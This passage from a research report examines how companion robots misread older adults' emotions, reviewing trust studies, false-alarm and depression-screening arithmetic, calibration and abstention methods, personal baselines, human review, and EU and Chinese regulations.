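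Gemini erred in the other direction, with scores 0.46 or 0.58 higher than the observers', depending on the version. Hong and colleagues describe this as better agreement, although both figures are slightly further from zero than the classifier's. Gemini's descriptions were closer to the observers' in overall meaning, but much of that advantage came from naming objects. When Gemini had to pick one of seven emotions, it did not match the observers significantly better than the face classifier did.

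When an older person lives alone, a robot will tend to raise false alarms if its software reads their emotions too negatively, and to miss distress if it reads them too positively.

Hong and colleagues then tested a robot that responded to emotion. Forty people, mostly from a university, assembled bags of sweets with materials that a wheeled robot delivered. In two of the three rounds, the robot was programmed to stop too far away. It gave a fixed apology after one of these failures, while after the other, Gemini described the person's reaction from a video clip and adapted the apology to it. For someone who appeared to be laughing, the apology began, "What a wonderful laugh!"

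In interviews, 31 of the 40 participants preferred the adapted apology. Hong and colleagues write that when the robot had misjudged people's emotion, most of those without experience of service robots still found the apology sincere, while others found it disrespectful or patronising. The phrase "very disrespectful" came from one participant, describing the repeated apology. They don't report how many apologies were based on a misjudged emotion or how many people accepted one, so this is evidence that people can react either way, but not of how often they do.

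The experiment also compared adapted apologies only with a fixed one, so it did not test whether people prefer accurate apologies to inaccurate ones. The adapted apologies tended to be longer and warmer, which may be why people liked them. Gemini's descriptions matched participants' own reports about equally well whether or not the participants preferred the adapted apology, so participants may have valued the attempt more than its accuracy.

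People trusted the robot less after a failed delivery. Neither apology restored their trust, and the wording made no clear difference. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in construction-style tasks. Whether the robot succeeded or failed affected trust the most, and its expressions repaired some of the loss but could not replace good performance. If a company sells a companion robot on its ability to understand feelings, users may come to see misreadings as failures to do its job.

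### Older adults' trust after a robot's mistakes

Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, measured older people's trust in a robot that made physical mistakes rather than misread their emotions. The robot offered food on a spoon to nine residents of an independent living facility near Pittsburgh, whose average age was 82. The first three attempts went well. During the next six, the robot made three planned mistakes, such as scooping up no food, spilling food on the person, or catching the bowl and flinging food at them.

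The residents filled in a trust questionnaire after every three attempts. Their ratings of the robot's reliability, competence and understandability, and of their faith in it, did not change significantly. Ten younger adults at a university lost trust on every measure except faith, and did not regain it while the errors continued.

The change in trust did not differ significantly between the two age groups, so the data don't establish Wald and colleagues' conclusion that older adults' trust is more resilient. With only nine residents, the study could also have missed a substantial drop in their trust. Some residents may have had no reason to trust the robot less, because only four of the nine said afterwards that they had seen it make a mistake, compared with eight of the nine younger adults whose answers were available.

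The residents also judged the robot by different standards from the younger adults. When they discussed using or buying one, 83% of their comments were about matters other than its performance, such as the loss of human contact or whether a particular person would accept it. Among the younger adults, the figure was 52%. None of the residents had experience with robots, while half of the younger group did, so either age or experience could explain the difference.

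### Misreadings that go unchallenged

Older people may not notice when a robot misreads their emotions, because they hear only its reply, and a reply such as "Tell me more about that" fits almost any emotion. Even when the reply is clearly wrong, they may let it pass out of politeness, assume they misheard or, if they have dementia, be unable to explain the problem. Many misreadings therefore probably go unchallenged, although this is an inference from studies of other errors and other users. Researchers could test this directly by giving older people accurate and inaccurate replies in live conversation and counting how often they object.

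There is some evidence that people complain when an error is obvious. Patients in the Paris hospital trial were frustrated when the robot ARI misheard them. A misread emotion may be harder to notice, because the reply may be only slightly too cheerful, whereas a misheard word often leads to a reply on the wrong subject.

A robot could make its estimate of a person's emotion easier to challenge by saying it aloud. In *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults*, Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues (2022) imagine a nursing home resident called Katie who says she is doing fine. Her robot replies, "Are you sure? But you're not smiling." Katie can correct the robot if it is wrong, but if Parkinson's disease had made it hard for her to smile, the question would also draw attention to a symptom she couldn't control.

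When an older person doesn't correct a robot's misreading, the error can mislead others too. A manufacturer that counts complaints will underestimate how often its robot misreads users. Software that learns from users' reactions may count a polite lack of objection as confirmation. A daughter who checks the robot's weekly summary will see only the emotion labels, which her mother has never had a chance to dispute.

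### False alarms and missed distress

Suppose a robot classifies 1,000 of a user's turns, and she is distressed in 5% of them. The software detects 70% of the distressed turns and correctly labels 80% of the others as not distressed. These figures are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable for natural conversation.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 35 | 190 | 225 |
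| No alarm | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 alarms are correct, or about 16%, even though the software is right about 79.5% of all turns.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − q))

where p is the share of turns that are distressed, s is the share of those that the software detects, and q is the share of other turns that it correctly passes. Changing one number at a time shows which matters most.

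| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| Detects 90% of distress | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Passes 95% of other turns | 35 | 48 | 42% |
| Distress in only 0.3% of turns | 2 | 199 | 1% |

Detecting more distress hardly makes an alarm more reliable, because nearly all the false alarms come from the much larger number of ordinary turns. The last row is plausible, since annotators labelled only about 0.3% of the short stretches of speech in the virtual coach recordings of older adults as sad or tense. Those people were having pleasant conversations with a machine, so distress might be more common in a care home, but a developer can't assume that.

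In the original example, a user who spoke 50 turns a day would set off about 11 alarms. A sensible company would not send all of these to her family, and would probably wait for several signs of distress before sending one. Waiting would remove many random errors but fewer persistent ones. If the classifier labels a woman's resting face as sad, it will repeat the mistake on many turns, and the repeated errors will look like strong evidence of distress. A few users could therefore account for most of the false alarms.

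Existing alert systems for older people usually rely on simpler signals. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes one in the Luyang district of Hefei, where over 600 older people who live alone have devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors. If a door sensor detects no activity for more than 24 hours, a community worker receives an alert. This can also be a false alarm, since the resident may have stayed in, but a phone call or a visit can usually confirm whether they are all right.

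An alert about a feeling is harder to check. If the daughter rings and her mother says "I'm fine", the daughter can't tell whether the robot was wrong, the sadness has passed, or her mother is hiding it. After enough such calls, she may start ignoring the alerts, including the correct ones. Frequent questions about her mood might also annoy the mother or make her worry that something is wrong. Both outcomes are plausible but not established.

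The 15 missed turns create a different problem, because nobody is told about them. Someone who hides her distress well may account for most of them. The misses leave her no worse off than having no robot, unless the robot's presence changes what other people do. A carer who trusts the robot to report sadness may stop asking about it, and a daughter may assume a week without alerts was a good one. The user could then be worse off than with no robot.

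### Wrong entries in a care record

An emotion label lasts longer if the robot or a member of staff enters it in a care record, which is a danger when the label is wrong. AI transcription tools, which social workers use to write up and summarise meetings, can also produce false statements about a person's state of mind, even though they process words and don't normally classify emotion. Social Work Today describes a case in which a tool's summary wrongly indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts.

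The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI transcription tools. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that many said the tools saved time, but they differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking accuracy. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the researchers' warning that inaccurate records could affect decisions about people.

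The social worker in the first case recognised the error, presumably because they had been at the meeting. A carer who reads a robot's entry the next morning wasn't there to see what happened. An entry such as "low mood on 12 of the last 14 days" also looks like two weeks of evidence, but the robot may have repeatedly misread the person's face in the same way. A doctor who saw the entry might reasonably suspect depression.

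Errors in records can also follow a pattern that no single reader would notice. Social Work Today describes research in which some models' summaries of long-term care records from an English local authority consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. Emotion software that reads certain faces or accents less accurately could distort records in a similar way, even if each entry looked plausible by itself.

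### Screening for depression

Depression screening is a more ambitious use of the same signals, because the system has to infer an illness rather than a passing feeling. In Liao, Su and colleagues' *Multimodal Depression Detection Through Conversational Interactions with an Emotion-Aware Social Robot* (2026), 22 people in Taiwan talked to Kebbi, a small commercial robot. A server combined their words, voices and facial movements to predict whether each had symptoms of depression. Participants were aged 19 to 55, most of them under 26, so the pilot provides no evidence about older people.

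After the conversation, participants filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question form on which a score of 10 or more indicates significant symptoms. Eight people reached that score. The totals below are calculated from results given separately for two groups of 11.

| | PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot flagged the person | 7 | 4 |
| Robot did not | 1 | 10 |

Seven of eight were detected, but with so few people the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 98%. The published overall results also don't match these totals. They imply three false flags instead of four, and an overall accuracy of 78.95%, which is 15 correct out of 19 people and is impossible with 22.

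Before meeting the robot, one of the two groups watched a video intended to stir their emotions. Liao and colleagues report better detection in that group, where the system found all three people with symptoms, while in the other group it missed one of five. It also predicted questionnaire scores more accurately in the video group, but the researchers advise caution because the sample was so small.

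The same arithmetic applies to screening for depression as to the alarm. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 older people were depressed and that the pilot's rates applied to them. The robot would flag about 88 of the 100 depressed people and about 257 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The flags might still be useful if they led only to a conversation with a nurse. It would be worse if staff treated a flag as a diagnosis, or the absence of one as proof that a person was not depressed. In the second case, the 12 depressed people the robot missed might find it harder to get help.

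In tests on recorded interviews, removing the words reduced accuracy much more than removing the voice or face. A robot that can hold a conversation could also ask the questionnaire's eight questions directly, as a nurse would. Reading the signs covertly would help only with people who don't answer honestly. The pilot could not show that it works for them, because it treated participants' answers to the same questionnaire as correct.

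### The Ryan pilot

The case for emotion-aware robots is that they may be better company than robots without this ability. Abdollahi and colleagues tested this with Ryan, a robot with an animated face, in a senior living facility in Colorado. The ten residents were 77 years old on average, showed signs of depression, and had suspected or diagnosed early dementia. Each had six conversations of about 15 minutes over three weeks, three with an "empathic" version of Ryan and three with a plain one. Half the residents started with the empathic version and half with the plain one.

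The empathic version estimated valence from the face and from the words, each on a scale from −1 to +1, and took the average.

In one exchange, a resident said of the conversation, "I had fun." The software scored his words at +0.75 and his face at −0.37, for a combined score of +0.19. If he meant what he said, the software had misread his face and his words corrected the error, but if he was being polite, his words may have hidden how he felt. He was talking to the plain version, which recorded the estimate but did not use it.

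The empathic version of Ryan chose its replies according to the estimate and showed facial expressions, including a smile when the user smiled. The residents said an average of 4.11 words per turn to this version and 3.71 to the plain one, a statistically significant difference of less than half a word. The software also detected more smiles and other positive expressions with the empathic version, but the effect on facial emotion was not significant in a statistical model.

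Residents' moods improved with both versions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rose from 7 before a session to 9 after it. Seven of the ten residents also had lower scores on a geriatric depression questionnaire at the end of the study, while two had higher ones. The study had no group without a robot, so the visits, the attention from researchers or the passage of time could explain part of the improvement. Because every resident met both versions, the change in depression scores can't be credited to either one.

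The extra words can't be credited to emotion recognition alone either, because the plain version also lacked facial expressions. Several residents mentioned the smile when researchers asked for comments. One liked Ryan when it smiled but called it "kind of crummy" when it didn't. To isolate the benefit of recognising emotion, the researchers would have needed a third version that smiled and sympathised at suitable points in the script without reading the user's emotions.

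Abdollahi and colleagues did not compare Ryan's estimates during the sessions with what residents felt, so the residents may have enjoyed talking to a robot that often misread them. Ryan also interrupted people who spoke slowly, because its speech software treated a long pause as the end of a sentence. One resident complained about this to the researchers but still described Ryan as fun to talk to. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the robot, which is a reason to want an independent trial.

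The pilot is nevertheless encouraging about companionship, because ten older people, most with mild cognitive problems, enjoyed a series of conversations with a machine. It does not show whether the machine needed to read their emotions.

### Dignity, deception and surveillance

Some objections would remain even if these robots never made a mistake. One is that sorting a person's feelings into categories and responding with a suitable script treats the person as a problem to manage. Another, which older people themselves raise, is that a care home might use the robot as a reason to provide less human company. In the feeding study, three older people accepted a robot only if it reduced a human caregiver's workload or if no caregiver was available. Some of the people who talked to Navel said it could not replace a human partner, and some felt its childlike appearance didn't suit its serious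 questions.

Defenders can answer that depending on other people also reduces a person's dignity. Two of the older adults in the feeding study said independence would be a reason to use such a robot. For someone who spends most of the day alone, the realistic alternative to a robot may be television rather than a visitor. These are reasonable arguments for companion robots, but they don't show that the robots need to recognise emotion. The residents in Colorado also felt better after talking to the version of Ryan that didn't respond to their feelings.

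The second objection is that the robot's sympathy is deceptive. When a user reports something unpleasant, Ryan can say, "I'm sorry to hear that!", although there is no good reason to think it feels sorry. One resident said he would have liked to take Ryan out to dinner, "but she wasn't hungry. Maybe next time." A lonely person could become attached to a machine because its sympathy seems real.

But he may have been joking, and people often enjoy a fiction without believing it. The residents also knew that Ryan was a robot, though people with advanced dementia may forget this. A user who knows she is talking to a machine can still make the more ordinary mistake of overestimating how accurately it reads her feelings. The residents strongly agreed that Ryan had empathised with them, with an average rating of 4.57 out of 5, although nobody had checked whether its estimates of their emotions were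 right.

The third objection is surveillance. To estimate emotion all day, a robot has to watch its user's face and listen to her conversations at home, including those with visitors who never agreed to it. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets and personal data it holds, after its owner dies. Xie says researchers don't yet know the answers.

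Supporters of monitoring usually reply that it can let people stay in their own homes, and that a care home may offer even less privacy. An older person may reasonably accept a door sensor for those reasons. But unlike the sensor, a conversational robot can record what she says and estimate her emotions. Her consent to the sensor therefore doesn't show that she would accept the robot, and her family's wish for reassurance is not the same as her consent.

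Greater accuracy would make false beliefs about the robot's understanding less common, but it would also make the surveillance more intrusive. The woman whose daughter cancelled a visit may say "I'm fine" to spare her daughter guilt. If the robot misreads her as cheerful, it leaves her alone with her disappointment, but if it reads her correctly and alerts her daughter, it reveals what she wanted to keep private.

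## What reduces misreading and the harm it does?

Better training data and training models to cope with missing channels make misreadings rarer, and appraisal dimensions may carry over better from one age group to another. Robots will still make mistakes, so their designers also have to decide what a robot should do when its estimate is doubtful. When the woman whose daughter cancelled a visit says "I'm fine", the robot can treat her as cheerful, ask her how she is, or give a reply that would suit her whether or not she is cheerful. To choose well, it needs a good measure of how likely its estimate is to be wrong.

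### Does 70% confidence mean right 70% of the time?

A classifier attaches a probability to each answer, and engineers call it calibrated if those probabilities match its record. Of all the turns that it labels with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

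ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a robot gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 12.5 points.

A program can be well calibrated and still recognize emotion poorly. On MELD's test set, where 48% of utterances are neutral, a program that labeled every utterance neutral with 48% confidence would have an expected calibration error of about zero.

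Emotion classifiers tend to be overconfident. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) describes a system that classifies four emotions from the voice and words in IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations. On speakers it had not trained on, its ECE was about 20 points. The researchers corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores z by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

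p(c) = exp(z(c) / T) / Σ exp(z(k) / T)

The researchers chose T using recordings held back from training, and it averaged about 2.7. If the four raw scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0, dividing them by 2.7 lowers the top probability from 81% to 47%. The emotions stay in the same order, so no answer changes. In the study, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to about 2 points.

In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, Usama and Jung (2026) built a measure of uncertainty into each classifier. Each channel divides its confidence among the emotions and a share that represents lack of evidence. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the system's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.2 points, compared with 15.3 for an ordinary fusion network. Both researchers work at Braindeck, a company that helped fund the study.

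Multimodal language models can be much worse calibrated. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UEmo-D1*, tested eight of them on 41 test sets and found average ECEs from 13 to 39 points. The team's own model, UEmo-D1, which chooses from a list of options without writing out any reasoning, had an ECE of 4.7. Part of that advantage probably comes from its training on other examples from the same sources as the test sets.

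Extra training made UEmo-D1 more overconfident. Two more passes through the data tripled its ECE to 14.2 points and lowered its accuracy by one point. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the ECE, to 9.3 points, and raised accuracy by 0.1 points. A company that checks only accuracy could send its robots an update that makes their confidence scores much less trustworthy.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested classifiers on photographs of faces degraded with noise, blur and other damage. At the worst level, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8% and the ECE rose to 26.9 points, which temperature scaling reduced only to 15.1. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of roughly 4 to 6.5 points for text classifiers, some tested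 on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the researchers fitted a new temperature to each test set, which requires labelled examples that a robot in a new user's living room does not have.

### When should a robot decline to answer?

A classifier can also abstain (give no answer) when its confidence is low. In *Emotion as a Distribution*, skipping the 20% of turns with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest from 70.5% to 74.3%. The table shows these results as counts per 1,000 turns.

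| | Answers every turn | Skips the most doubtful 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 705 | 594 |
| Wrong | 295 | 206 |
| No answer | 0 | 200 |

By skipping turns when in doubt, the robot avoids 89 errors but loses 111 correct estimates. Skipping is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than losing about 1.25 correct estimates, which is plausible for an alert but less obvious for the wording of a reply. The system measured doubt by how widely its estimate was spread over a grid of valence and arousal. The classifier's ordinary confidence identified errors better, however many turns the researchers skipped.

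Usama and Jung had more success by looking for conflict between the channels. If b_words(i) is the confidence that the words give to emotion i, and b_voice(j) is the confidence that the voice gives to emotion j, the conflict is

c = Σ b_words(i) × b_voice(j), over all pairs in which i and j differ

Suppose the words "I'm fine" score 0.6 for happy and 0.2 for neutral, while the flat voice scores 0.6 for sad and 0.2 for neutral. Each channel leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned for lack of evidence. The conflict is then 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.60. On IEMOCAP, accuracy was substantially lower when conflict exceeded 0.4. The robot would therefore have good reason to ask her how she is, even though each channel is fairly confident.

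The system got about 157 of every 1,000 IEMOCAP turns wrong, and about 126 of those errors were among the 200 turns where the channels conflicted most. Skipping those turns would leave about 31 errors in 800 answers. The researchers had trained the conflict measure to rise when the system was wrong, but even without that training it found 71% of the errors, compared with 58% for an ordinary measure of uncertainty. The conflict measure can't catch errors when the channels agree. In one case, laughter and crying were hard to tell apart, and both channels indicated the wrong emotion.

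The result may not carry over to natural conversation. When Usama and Jung moved the system from IEMOCAP to recordings of natural Korean conversation, its accuracy was 62.3% overall and over 90% on the half of the turns where it was most confident. About 71% of the Korean turns are neutral, so the confident half may consist largely of neutral turns, which matter little to a carer looking for distress.

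How confident a robot should be before it answers depends on what it will do with the answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers a version of the problem with penalties for both errors and declining to answer. If every error has a penalty of 1 and asking the user has a penalty of r, the robot should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − r. If r is 0.3, the threshold is 70%.

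If a false alarm does harm F and missed distress does harm M, an alert is worthwhile when the probability of distress is above F / (F + M). The threshold is 50% if the errors are equally harmful and 20% if a miss is four times as harmful. Both rules require calibrated probabilities, because a robot that reports 80% confidence when it is right half the time will answer in cases where it should ask.

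Low confidence can mean that the face is ambiguous, in which case people would disagree about it too, or that the image is unlike anything in the training data. Inoshita and Ueno distinguish these cases by comparing five separately trained networks. If all five split their probability evenly between happy and sad, the face is probably ambiguous and the robot could ask the person. If some give nearly all their probability to happy and others to sad, the image is probably unfamiliar and the robot should disregard it. The average of the five predictions is the same in both cases, so a single confidence score can't separate them.

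The method's results are modest so far. When Inoshita and Ueno set it to reject 70% of the damaged images, it kept 18% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces, compared with 10% for a single confidence score. It was also worse than a single score at detecting faces with the centre covered, a drawback for a robot whose user often rests her chin on her hand.

### Learning one person's normal

Software often misreads an older face because it compares that face with other people's. A robot that lives with one person can compare her with herself instead, by expressing each measurement x as a distance from her own average m, in units of her own standard deviation s:

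z = (x − m) / s

If a person's lip corners score 1.2 when her face is relaxed, a score of 1.2 converts to a z-score of about zero, so the software should not label her sad because of it.

How much data the robot needs depends on how much she varies from day to day. If her daily average has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average over n independent days is s / √n. With s = 0.4, the robot needs 16 days to bring the standard error down to 0.1. A hundred turns from one afternoon can't replace those days, because they share the same mood and lighting. She doesn't have to label any emotions for this, but she or someone who knows her would have to if the company wanted to retrain the classifier on her recordings.

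There is little evidence of how much personalisation would improve accuracy for older users. In a review of 42 papers, *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues, 2025), personalisation mostly concerns the robot's voice, appearance, behaviour and services. These choices can make people more willing to accept a robot, but acceptance does not show that the robot reads their emotions correctly. Fiorini and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each member of hospital staff, but the classifiers' high scores were probably inflated.

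A personal baseline can also hide an illness. If a user is already depressed when the robot arrives, the robot will treat her flat voice and still face as normal. This is a realistic risk, since all ten residents in the Ryan pilot showed signs of depression at the start.

A baseline that keeps updating can absorb a later decline as well. Suppose the robot replaces 5% of the baseline each day:

m_new = 0.95 × m_old + 0.05 × x

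If a user's voice becomes flatter and stays that way, a baseline that gives each new day a 5% weight will have absorbed 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, of the change after 30 days, and the robot will register only about a fifth of it. A baseline that never updates avoids this problem but would mistake the lasting effects of a stroke for a change of mood. A reasonable compromise is to keep both the original baseline and a recent one, and look for a gap between them. Because no baseline can reveal a condition that was there from the first day, a nurse could also give the user a depression questionnaire when the robot arrives.

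### Asking, and accepting the answer

A tentative reply does less harm when it is wrong. The woman can disagree more easily with "That sounds disappointing, or didn't you mind too much?" than with "You're sad." The reply should refer to the cancelled visit rather than her face. A spoken question is also safer than a concerned expression on the robot's screen, which she might misread. Olatunji and colleagues cite early studies in which older adults misidentified the emotions robots displayed.

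A robot that asked about the user's emotion in the most doubtful 20% of 50 daily turns would ask ten times a day, which would soon become tiresome. Most of the time it can give a reply that suits several emotions, asking only when the answer would change what it does next.

A user should be able to correct the robot just by saying "No, I'm just tired", and the robot should also correct any stored record of the misreading. If a user says they are fine, the robot should drop the subject. They may not feel fine, though, so developers shouldn't use such answers as training labels.

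The same principle applies to actions. Olatunji and colleagues describe robots that wait for the user's agreement and others that announce an action and go ahead unless the user objects. Waiting takes more conversation but leaves the user in control. In one experiment they describe, older adults did practical tasks with a robot at a low and a high level of autonomy, and generally preferred the level that kept them actively involved. For an alert about mood, this suggests asking, "Would you like me to tell your daughter?" Sending the alert unless the user objects is riskier, because the user may not have heard the announcement.

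Few studies ask older people directly whether they want a robot to read their emotions. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, surveyed 199 people in China about six ways of interacting with a robot. Voice and vision were the most popular, and emotion-based interaction was moderately acceptable. Only about 21 respondents were 65 or over, so the survey mostly shows what middle-aged people expect to want. Olatunji and colleagues list fear of dependence, cost, privacy and security, and loss of autonomy as the main barriers to assistive technology. They also warn that designers may rely on their own assumptions about what older people think.

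### Human review before an alert changes care

A person should check an alert before anyone changes a user's medication, visits or care plan, because even a fairly accurate system can produce five false alarms out of every six. Human review helps only if the reviewer has evidence to assess, so a useful alert would include what the user said, how this differs from their usual behaviour, what they answered when the robot asked, and any condition that affects their face or voice.

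It would be impractical for staff to review every doubtful turn. If 100 residents each spoke 50 turns a day, the most doubtful 20% would come to 1,000 turns a day. Staff could realistically review only the alerts that the software proposes after combining evidence from several days.

The same care should apply to records. A colleague can check an entry such as "On Tuesday she said she was disappointed that her daughter hadn't come" by asking her. If staff record a label such as "low mood" at all, they should mark it as a machine's estimate, because a colleague can't check it in the same way.

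### Testing a robot before people rely on it

A company should test the finished robot with its intended users, where they live, using the robot's own camera and microphones, rather than rely on a benchmark score. If it plans to sell to people with dementia, Parkinson's disease or the effects of a stroke, the trial has to include them. The trial should also last for weeks. Olatunji and colleagues criticise researchers' reliance on short tests, which can't show how people get on with a robot once the novelty has gone.

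The researchers would need to ask both participants and carers who know them how the participants felt, because either source can miss something. They should report the robot's accuracy by age group and health condition, including its accuracy for the people it read worst. One group should use the same robot with emotion recognition switched off, to test whether the feature helps.

Because distress is rare, such a trial has to be large. Estimating a detection rate of about 70% to within 10 points either way requires

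n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

distressed turns for each group of users. If 5% of turns are distressed, that means recording about 1,600 turns per group. If only 0.3% are, as in the virtual coach recordings, it means about 27,000. The real requirement is higher still, because turns from the same person resemble each other.

Choosing a robot by accuracy alone can also mean choosing the one that does more harm. The table compares two invented systems over 1,000 turns, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

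| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed distress | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 150 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| Total harm, if a miss is 5 times as bad | 200 | 165 |
| Total harm, if a miss is 10 times as bad | 250 | 290 |

Robot B is more accurate, but Robot A is the better choice if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Users, families and carers should help decide how much worse a miss is before anyone sees the results, so that the company can't choose a ratio that makes its product look better. The company should also repeat the calibration tests after every software update.

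### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This includes systems that read the face or voice, but not those that read only a transcript, even though words are often the best evidence of valence. The Act's introductory recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of an obvious smile or frown. A robot can therefore record that a person smiled without counting as an emotion recognition system, but it does count as one if it infers that the person is happy.

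| Applies from | Rule | Consequence for a companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | A care home's robot should not infer the moods of staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | A care home has to tell residents, and visitors whose faces or voices the robot analyses |
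| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems | The manufacturer has to manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and declare accuracy |

The recitals justify the ban partly by the technology's limited reliability and by differences in how people express emotion across cultures and situations. Outside workplaces and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Among other duties, manufacturers of high-risk systems must state, where appropriate, how well each system performs for the particular groups it is meant for. This could require a manufacturer to publish results for older users.

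Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the systems affected. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Robots sold during the delay may therefore never have to meet the accuracy requirements.

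The duty to inform people comes from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which now applies (Daws, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, August 2026). Older systems that generate synthetic content have a short extension, but it doesn't cover the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duty falls on whoever deploys the system, such as a care home, but not on a daughter who buys a robot for her mother, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Visitors to the mother's home may therefore never learn that the robot is analysing their faces unless the company running the service tells them.

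### China's draft rules

While the EU restricts emotion recognition, China has proposed requiring some companies to use it. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider must be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and must intervene if it finds extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm, a person must take over the conversation and the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact.

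Under the draft, providers must also guide older users to name an emergency contact, and must notify that contact if they find a danger to the user's life, health or property. They may not offer older users a service that imitates a relative. Final rules can differ from a draft, so a manufacturer would need to check the adopted wording before relying on any of these provisions.

Current software should be able to detect an explicit statement about suicide if it transcribes the words correctly, but speech recognition makes more errors when people sound sad. Detecting "extreme emotion" in someone who doesn't mention it is far less reliable, particularly from an older person's face and voice. If a provider set a low threshold to be sure of complying, relatives would get many false alarms, but a high threshold would miss people who hide their distress. The safest way to meet such a duty would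 be to treat the estimate as a reason to ask the user, and to have a trained person consider her answer before anyone calls her family.
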